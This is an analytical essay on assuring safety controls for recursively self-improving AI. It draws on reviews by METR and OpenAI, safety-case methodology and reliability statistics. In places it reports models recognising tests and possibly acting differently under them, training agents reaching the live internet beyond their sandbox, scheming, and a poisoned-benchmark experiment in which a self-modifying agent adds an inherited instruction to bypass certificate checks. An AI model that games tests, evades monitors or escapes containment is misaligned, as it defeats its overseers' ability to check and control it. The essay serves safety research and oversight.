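# Can safety controls on recursively self-improving AI be assured in novel situations?

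## What is being asked: self-improvement, controls and assurance

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Each version of the system between two modifications is one generation. Developers put controls around such systems. A control is anything meant to keep the system within set limits, from safety training to an off switch. Even if these controls work in every condition their developers have tried, that does not by itself justify the claim that they will keep working when the system, its successors or its surroundings change in untried ways. Assurance is justified confidence that a control will work, based on evidence that other people can examine.

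*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea of machines that improve machines back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes people at every such task also outdoes them at designing machines, and the machines it designs can then take over the design work. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

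### From assistance to a closed loop

Good's account begins with a machine that already surpasses its makers. Actual development approaches that point gradually, through stages that differ in which decisions people still make. In the mildest case, AI assists human researchers, who choose the question and judge the result while the system writes the code or runs the experiment. Further along, an AI system leads the research under supervision. It chooses and interprets the experiments, while people set the goals and can refuse a step. The process becomes a closed loop when one generation of AI can follow another without any human decision.

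The boundaries between these degrees are blurred. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they had to decide whether the term applies when people still carry out some of the steps and AI only speeds up the process, or when the system does all the work and people only supply hardware and approve proposals. Conitzer worries that the approvers may lose track of what is going on and let the process continue because the AI itself argues that it is safe. Judges may already defer to fairly simple risk scores when they decide on bail, a setting they know well. A process in which a human approves each new generation could therefore differ little from a closed loop.

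Usage also varies. The definition in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers only fully autonomous self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also refers only to that case in its much-quoted sentence "We are not there yet". The sentence therefore doesn't rule out milder degrees of self-improvement.

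### Where things stood in late 2026

The closest outside look at those milder degrees is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and held about 15 interviews with key employees.

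METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints METR's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

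METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. That would be the obvious rival explanation, since models have generally improved as developers trained them with more compute. Steady growth in training compute could still account for much of the steady progress, but not for the change in pace. The finding also does not cover the computing power used to run AI agents, which may be part of how AI speeds up research. METR also asked whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would slow progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence that it would, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in the answer.

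Outsiders cannot check the exclusion of compute, or much else. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but outsiders still need it to check METR's work. Full publication would not have settled the argument, because METR found much of the redacted material open to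 several readings, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention disagreements within METR's own team.

The measurement has its own weaknesses. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the gains in messier work. If progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, any ratio of later progress to it will be too high. The acceleration is also clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, but grants that someone with only the public models could argue that the rate was unchanged apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

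Anthropic's own figures for how much AI speeds up its work vary widely, depending on what is measured. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output; others at METR disagree. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two and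 allowed for a higher figure.

None of this amounts to a closed loop. METR learned from its interviews that AI mostly assists researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish understood METR to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which implies that it has not happened yet.

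The pace already matters for controls because evidence about them becomes outdated. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. By the end of October, any test of a control on the July model applied to a system two models behind the newest.

### Controls, and knowing that they work

Anthropic wrote that if AI systems become able to fully build their own successors, securing them, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour will all become more important. There are six main kinds of control. Safety training changes the model itself so that it tends to refuse harmful requests and follow its instructions. Monitoring means that people or other programs watch what the system does, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out, for signs of trouble. Restricted permissions keep the system from using passwords, tools and files that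 its task does not require. Isolation confines it to machines with no open route to the internet or the developer's other systems. Human approval holds back an action or modification until a person accepts it. Shutdown stops the system, but only if the shutdown mechanism works and someone notices the problem in time.

A control can work without anyone having good grounds to believe that it does. The safety brake of a lift, for example, clamps the car to its guide rails if the car drops too fast. If a fitter installed the brake correctly twenty years ago and nobody has looked at it since, it may be in perfect order, but the building's owner has no good grounds for telling the tenants so. An inspector can supply those grounds, without changing the brake, by loading the car, letting it run too fast and watching the brake grip. The grounds hold for roughly that load, that speed and those rails.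 If the owner later fits a heavier car, the brake may still stop it, but the inspector's certificate is no longer a reason to think so. Assurance can also be well founded but wrong, as when a careful inspector misses a hairline crack.

The same separation has come up over Anthropic's published risk reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. This criticism concerned the argument for safety, and the risk may still have been as low as Anthropic thought. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July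 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How conditions can be new

The heavier lift car is a novel condition, meaning a situation in which no one tested the control. For AI systems, it helps to distinguish between new inputs, new capabilities and modification.

A situation can be novel because the input is new. The system and its controls are unchanged, but the request, file or setting is one that no test contained. All software has this problem. A payroll program can run for years before an employee's name or date of birth breaks it. Programmers respond with broader tests, input checks, and limits on the damage a failure can do.

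New capabilities are less familiar. The system can do something that it could not do when its developers tested the control. An ordinary program rarely gains abilities unexpectedly, because programmers write its functions, but a trained model can acquire abilities that nobody specified. A control may have worked only because the model lacked those abilities. For example, an isolated machine with a flaw in its defences is secure against any system that cannot find the flaw. Conitzer doubts that people clearly anticipated several of the safety failures in leading models over the last two years, including the precise nature of the recent hacking incidents.

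Modification changes the system or the control itself. Updates also change ordinary software after engineers have tested it, so they test it again, but people write the updates and run the tests without the program's involvement. Under recursive self-improvement, the system that a control restrains may write its successor's code, produce the data for its successor's safety training, or rewrite the monitor. Perhaps the nearest everyday precedent is malware that switches off a computer's antivirus program, although malware comes from outside the computer.

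In a self-improving system all of this tends to arrive together. A modification brings new capabilities, which lead to new inputs because people give a more able system harder jobs and wider access. It is hard to list the resulting conditions in advance. Conitzer's working group filled a spreadsheet with things that ought to be true before anyone starts, ranging from fewer weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the members having different futures in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, some an AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow, and some an AI whose concepts are beyond human understanding. Hardened computer networks would help a good deal in one of these futures and perhaps not at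 all in another, and Conitzer does not see how anyone would argue that AI development will stop short of the most extreme one.

### The argument against assurance

These distinctions make it possible to state the case against assurance in steps.

1. Developers test controls in familiar conditions, or in conditions they know how to set up.
2. Self-modification creates conditions outside those.
3. The system may act against the test, by behaving differently when it is under test, or against the control itself.
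4. No available method covers the difference between the conditions developers have tested and the conditions that self-modification creates.
5. Therefore nobody can assure the controls where their failure would be worst.

Developers test in familiar conditions almost by definition, though they can make more situations familiar by rehearsing them before they arise. How much self-modification weakens earlier evidence depends on how much the system changes. Most of that evidence may still apply to a successor that differs slightly from its parent, but it may no longer apply after many such small changes.

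AI differs from lifts because an AI system may act against the test, whereas a lift's brake works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Recent AI models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) from tests of their capability, according to a finding of 16 November 2026 in METR's *Notes*. This ability is not misconduct, and the premise is only that misconduct may happen, but the ability still weakens the evidence from tests. A clean result could mean that the system is safe or only that it behaves safely in tests, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

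The argument depends mostly on the claim that no available method covers the difference. This is hard to establish because it is a negative claim about every existing method. Impossibility theorems support it for some very general cases, but not for every restricted system that someone might build. A single method that reliably carried evidence from each generation to the next would refute it. If a method did so only for some properties or some kinds of change, a narrower conclusion would still hold.

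The phrase "where their failure would be worst" relies on an unstated assumption that danger and novelty rise together, so that the generations furthest from the tests can also do the most damage. This is plausible, since both grow with capability, but it does not have to be true. A mediocre system with access to a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one on an isolated machine, and developers choose how much access to give.

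The conclusion is that nobody is in a position to promise that the controls will hold, not that they will fail or even that they will probably fail. They might hold through every generation, just as the brake that nobody inspected might stop the car, and the conclusion would still be true. It also leaves open whether to go ahead, wait or pause, since that depends on how much assurance people should demand for a given risk.

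## What verification would have to establish

Nobody can verify the sentence "the controls will hold". Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets a stated requirement, and that sentence states none. A version open to checking is longer: for every generation up to N, and for every condition in a stated set, the system together with its control meets the specification. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. If M_n stands for generation n, K_n for the control around it, C for the set of conditions and S for the specification, the claim becomes:

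For every n from 1 to N and every c in C, M_n under K_n meets S in c.

Without N, a developer may mean only the current model while the public takes the same words as a promise about all its descendants. Without a written set of conditions, the developer can dismiss any failure afterwards as a case the claim never covered, so no observation could count against the claim. Including every possible condition would prevent this, but then no finite amount of testing could support the claim.

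The claim pairs the model with its control because a safety record depends on both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on monitoring and sandboxing (a form of isolation) while it trains a model, and more on the model's alignment once the model has wider access. A clean record from training therefore describes the model inside its sandbox. If the claim mentions only "the system", someone may apply that record to a setting without the sandbox. The control needs its own index n because it can also change between generations.

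A vague specification leaves people arguing over whether a failure took place. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. That plainly breaks a rule against contact with the live internet, but reviewers could argue over whether it breaks a rule against "serious harm". The word "meets" is also ambiguous, since it can mean always or almost always. Tests of a trained model can support at most "almost always", and someone then has to specify how often it may fail.

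### Five things to show

To establish the claim, and to make it worth having, a developer would need to show that:

1. the specification captures the harm people want to avoid;
2. the set C covers the conditions that will in fact occur;
3. the first generation, under its control, meets the specification throughout C;
4. every accepted modification preserves this result, and preserves the control;
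5. the system under check cannot alter the checking process.

If the first generation satisfies a safety rule and every accepted modification preserves that result, then all later generations satisfy the rule too, by mathematical induction. But people can still come to harm when this formal claim is true. A model could obey a rule against network traffic and still write a weakness into its successor's training data. Further tests against the rule would not reveal the problem, because the rule does not cover training data.

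The set of conditions can also be too small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and later restored limited access. It therefore added these conditions to the set only after they had occurred. That was tolerable because only some employees had the model and the company could withdraw it.

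Checking the first generation is the most familiar task because it resembles testing any finished product, though detecting rare failures requires very large samples. For the step from one generation to the next, developers can use a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed modification before it takes effect. The gate must be sound, meaning that whatever it accepts meets the specification. Whether a proof can guarantee this for a system that rewrites itself is a hard question.

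*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a bad modification outlasted its cause. The system they studied, Hyperagents, has a meta-agent that modifies both a task agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The researchers poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification, the step in which a program confirms that it has reached the genuine website. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Because the researchers poisoned the benchmark on purpose, the experiment shows that such inheritance is possible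 but not how often it happens.

The developers could have caught this flaw by keeping a requirement to verify certificates and testing every successor against it. That safeguard fails if the system can rewrite the test. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the evaluation now measures something else. They ask for separate evidence about the individual update, the successors that inherit it and any change to the improvement mechanism, because such a change may invalidate earlier verification. In the studies they reviewed, researchers who evaluated reused improvement mechanisms looked more at capability gains than at whether constraints survived and people could still intervene, so there is little evidence on whether safety controls persist from one generation to the next.

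### A risk budget across generations

Developers can never show that the probability of failure is zero, so they need a version of the claim that allows for some risk. Let p_n be the probability that generation n fails, given that every generation before it held. Let e be the total risk that people are willing to accept over the whole chain. The controls hold throughout with a probability equal to the product of all the terms (1 − p_n), so the requirement is:

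(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_N) ≥ 1 − e

If the total risk of failure across 100 generations is limited to 1% and every generation is allowed the same failure probability p, then (1 − p)^100 must be at least 0.99, so p can be at most about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If a developer can show only that each generation is 99% safe, the chance that all 100 are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per generation, that chance is about 90%. With 1,000 generations and the same total risk, p can be at most about one in 100,000.

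Dividing the budget equally does not work for an endless chain of generations, because any fixed probability of failure above zero makes an eventual failure certain. The allowances would have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays within e. If the first generation were allowed a 0.5% probability of failure and each later generation half as much as its parent, the tenth would be allowed about one failure in 100,000. The later generations would then need the strongest evidence, although they are furthest from the original tests.

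The arithmetic doesn't settle how much total risk people should accept. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an illustrative limit: the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people should stay below one in ten million. They don't claim that a case built on their sketch would be sound, but the limit gives a sense of scale. If each of the three models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 counts as a generation, the pace is about nine a year, and the limit would allow each generation a probability of only about one in 90 million.

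The condition "given that every generation before it held" matters because generations share code, data and flaws. Suppose each modification has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a hidden flaw, which all later generations inherit, and that a generation carrying the flaw fails one time in ten. Someone who assesses each modification separately, assuming a sound parent, gets a failure probability of one in 100,000 per generation, or 0.1% over 100 generations. But a generation can also fail because of an inherited flaw that has not yet caused a failure. The conditional probability of failure therefore rises from one in 100,000 towards one in 10,000 over successive generations, and the total comes to about 0.9%.

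Linked failures can also make the total risk smaller than it would be if the generations failed independently. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared blind spot makes all 100 generations fail, and otherwise none fail, the chain's chance of failure is also one in 10,000. The failure rates of single generations are not enough to determine whether their failures are linked, so a developer also has to know what the generations have in common.

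### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in other industries make claims of this kind in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, the approach spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on fixed design rules, which had given companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are so hard to write or review.

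The formal claim fits this format easily. The specification and the risk budget become the objective, and the set of conditions becomes the scope. In the argument, writers of a case break the main claim into smaller ones and explain why these together establish it. Evidence supports the smallest claims. A defeater is a reason which, if true, would make one of these steps fail. Writers look for defeaters and either answer them or narrow the claim.

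Change over time is harder for a safety case to cover. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the system uses up the buffer, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one. Under rapid self-improvement, that could happen with every generation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that a case should record how the system can change while the claim is in force. In its worked example, the company RobotCorp assures its own configured version of an AI agent but takes the underlying model as supplied. This division is not possible for a self-improving system, because the underlying model also changes.

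A developer might write a short safety case for a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its main claim might be that the probability of the model taking any unauthorised action outside the research cluster during the run is at most one in 10,000. The case would cover only a specified starting version of the model, amount of training and set of tools, with no internet connection. The developer would argue that a breach requires the model to try to get out and both the sandbox and the monitoring to fail. The developer would also have to rely on results from smaller runs.

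| Supporting claim | Evidence | How novelty could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not try to get out | Review of what training rewarded; attempts by testers to provoke such behaviour; records of internal use | Training changes the model, so the evidence describes an earlier version |
| The sandbox holds if it does try | Attacks on the sandbox by the strongest models available | The model becomes better at finding flaws than the models that attacked |
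| Monitoring catches an escape in time to stop it | Staged escapes; drills that measure response times | The escape takes a form that nobody staged, or the model's written reasoning no longer reveals it |
| Findings from smaller runs carry over | Trends across runs of increasing size | An ability appears only at full scale |

If each of the three barriers failed independently one time in 25, all three would fail together about one time in 15,600, which is within the budget. But a single jump in capability could weaken all of them at once, and then the developer couldn't find the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates. The same problem arises with linked generations, but here it occurs within a single run.

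The claim about scale bears on a decision OpenAI faced in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. That order is sensible, but OpenAI would still have to infer from the smaller runs what will happen at full size. Defeaters can also be quite ordinary. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes.

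A common safety argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever it attempts, but new capabilities can invalidate all arguments of this kind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted such arguments for risks like irreversible loss of control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. It added that much more capable models may need different arguments and evidence. A developer who relies on a model's inability to do harm has to notice when the model gains the relevant abilities, and needs another argument ready by then.

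### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which the company treats as "an aspirational north star".

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the technical side into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean up their training data and avoid rewarding models that cheat on tasks. They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which a training run may not proceed. They should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the run, which partly addresses the worry that the attackers in earlier tests were too weak. They should also keep records of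 what agents do in storage that nobody can later overwrite, which protects one part of the checking process from the system being checked.

Several senior people should review each safety case, and each should have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. In the Hyperagents experiment, such tracing would have shown which successors carried the bad instruction.

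OpenAI conceded that "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to produce safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Practice and better tools could make individual safety cases more thorough, but if each level of capability brings new behaviour, evidence from one level will not establish safety at the next. The concession therefore matters most for whether the conditions cover what will happen and whether modifications preserve safety. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover how staff and customers use models.

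OpenAI has moved towards doing this. By 18 November, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also acknowledged that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside critic thezvi welcomed the guidelines as a large improvement but doubted that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He objected to listing risks one by one, and wanted an attempted breach to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. His second point concerns the specification, because a rule that counts only successful escapes discards the evidence from failed ones.

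In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its evidence as embedded assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess claims much like those in the table, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and cannot read the company's internal messages. She argued that conversations with employees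 help outsiders find their blind spots, which matters a good deal when the worry is a condition nobody thought to list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

InfoCom reports that a later proposal from OpenAI would require developers to provide new evidence that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Such a technique could make a model considerably more capable without triggering a new review, unless the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity detected the gain.

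### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at York, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. They argue that the success of safety cases in dangerous industries, the usual justification for using them in AI, supports their use only if AI developers also adopt the techniques used in those industries.

Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature confines the safety case to the decision to deploy, so that a model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems at the end and found none. In established industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Their example is aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Engineers do test the engines, for example by throwing birds at them,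 but the tests are one step in a longer argument. This matters for novel conditions because a record of harmless behaviour covers only the situations tested, while a design feature, such as the lack of any physical connection to a network, can also provide safety in situations nobody tried.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers build safety arguments. One published framework uses test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The test results may be accurate and still not support so broad a claim. Feakins and colleagues also object to making separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review of the field, similarly finds that new AI safety practices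 are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it.

Feakins and colleagues propose replacing a final check with a process that starts from hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. Developers would remove the hazards they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record what remains. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. In British practice, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Their example of a remaining risk is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. In tests, OpenAI and Apollo cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% with a special training method. If every case of scheming led to a failure, even a rate of 0.5% would be 50 times the allowance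 in the example of 100 generations. Other controls may stop many of those cases, but the developer would have to argue that explicitly.

The safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram found in the safety cases of three quarters of British military aircraft by 2014. The top-level goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below lists two hazardous events: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event branches into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence at the bottom. A reader can follow any branch down to see which evidence supports which claim.

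OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by bringing the argument forward into training, but a case that stops before deployment still covers only part of a system's life. The engineering approach does not remove the difficulty with novelty either. Feakins and colleagues accept that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for frontier AI, and they expect formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of software, to be difficult to apply to such complex models. Their approach also depends on a record of why people made each design decision. Once a system designs its own successor, some of those reasons will come from the system, and a reviewer will need independent grounds for believing them.

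## How far test results reach beyond the conditions tested

Test results are most informative when developers draw the tests at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. Developers can then use simple arithmetic to work out how strong the evidence is when no test fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system fails in a proportion p of its uses. It passes one random trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, a developer can ask how large p could be before such a run would be implausibly lucky. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the p that solves:

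(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer can put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has the side effect, the risk could still be as high as one in 500.

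The rule asks a great deal of anyone who has to keep to a risk budget for a chain of generations. An allowance of one in 10,000 per generation covers everything that generation does. If people use it a million times and any one failure counts, the failure rate per use, q, has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − q)^1,000,000 ≤ 0.0001

That puts q at about one in 10 billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30 billion trials without a failure, which would take about 950 years at one trial a second. Running trials in parallel shortens this, but at nine generations a year, testers have only about 40 days for each generation. They would have to run roughly 8,600 trials a second, judge every result correctly, and then start again with the successor.

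The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one request may amount to little more than a single test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines cases where an assessor cannot rule out dependence between tests. If the other evidence for reliability is weak, further successes add little, and they can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence under some beliefs that the assessor has no grounds to exclude.

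### Why testing alone falls short of very high reliability

Aircraft software engineers faced similar numbers decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with ten thousand copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

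Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether repairing faults could shorten the testing. Programmers fix a fault after each failure and then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take longer to find.

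Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target if a system received only one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Some controls on AI come closer to this case. A shutdown mechanism, for example, rarely has to act, and an engineer can trigger it thousands of times a day, but only in conditions the engineer knows how to set up.

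Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. An assessor with no opinion might start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes in n trials, the updated belief has the density (n + 1)s^n. The probability of n more successes is the average of s^n under that belief:

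∫₀¹ (n + 1)s^(2n) ds = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

If nothing else is known about a system that has passed a million trials, it has only about an even chance of passing a million more, and the same holds for any large number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini obtained the same result for hours of operation. Someone with no prior knowledge who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failure.

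A stronger prior belief in a system's reliability reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

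Littlewood and Strigini applied the same reasoning to development methods. Starting from a uniform prior, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. A developer whose controls had held for nine generations could claim a probability of 10/11 that they would hold for the tenth. The remaining 9% chance of failure is about 900 times the allowance of one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that all the generations are comparable draws, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this kind of similarity holds even for ordinary software products.

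They also examined the idea that trust can grow through a series of small changes, each left in operation long enough to build its own record. Hopeful accounts of recursive self-improvement describe something similar. Mechanical engineers can work this way when they replace one weak part and understand how the change affects the others. In software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and some large programs stopped becoming more reliable because the next repair was as likely to do harm as good. Building a record for each change also takes time, and an AI generation that is replaced after 40 days leaves a short one.

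Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. But as the statistical doubt shrinks, doubts about the simulation and the program that judges its results matter more. If that program cannot detect one kind of failure, 30 billion clean results provide no evidence about that kind. The lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, so it may be possible to show a far lower rate for a short, fixed shutdown routine than for the model it stops. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that nobody can ever show a failure rate better than one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

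### The untested share

All these calculations assume that the system is tested under the same conditions in which it will be used, and that it behaves the same way in tests and in use. The second assumption may be false for a system that recognises tests. Under recursive self-improvement, nobody can sample all the conditions a successor will meet, because some of them do not exist yet.

Let w be the share of future uses that fall outside the tested conditions, a the failure rate inside those conditions and b the failure rate outside them. Then:

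overall failure rate = (1 − w) × a + w × b

After n clean trials a is at most about 3/n, with the usual 95% confidence. The trials put no limit on b unless someone assumes a connection between the two kinds of conditions, so b could be as high as 1. The best available bound is therefore:

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

More tests shrink the first term but don't change the second. If w is 1%, the bound is about 1.3% after 1,000 trials and 1.0003% after a million. After 30 billion it is still 1%, which would allow 10,000 failures in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini recommended the same kind of caution when a modelling assumption might be false. At the very least, they suggested, an assessor can count every violation of the assumption as a failure.

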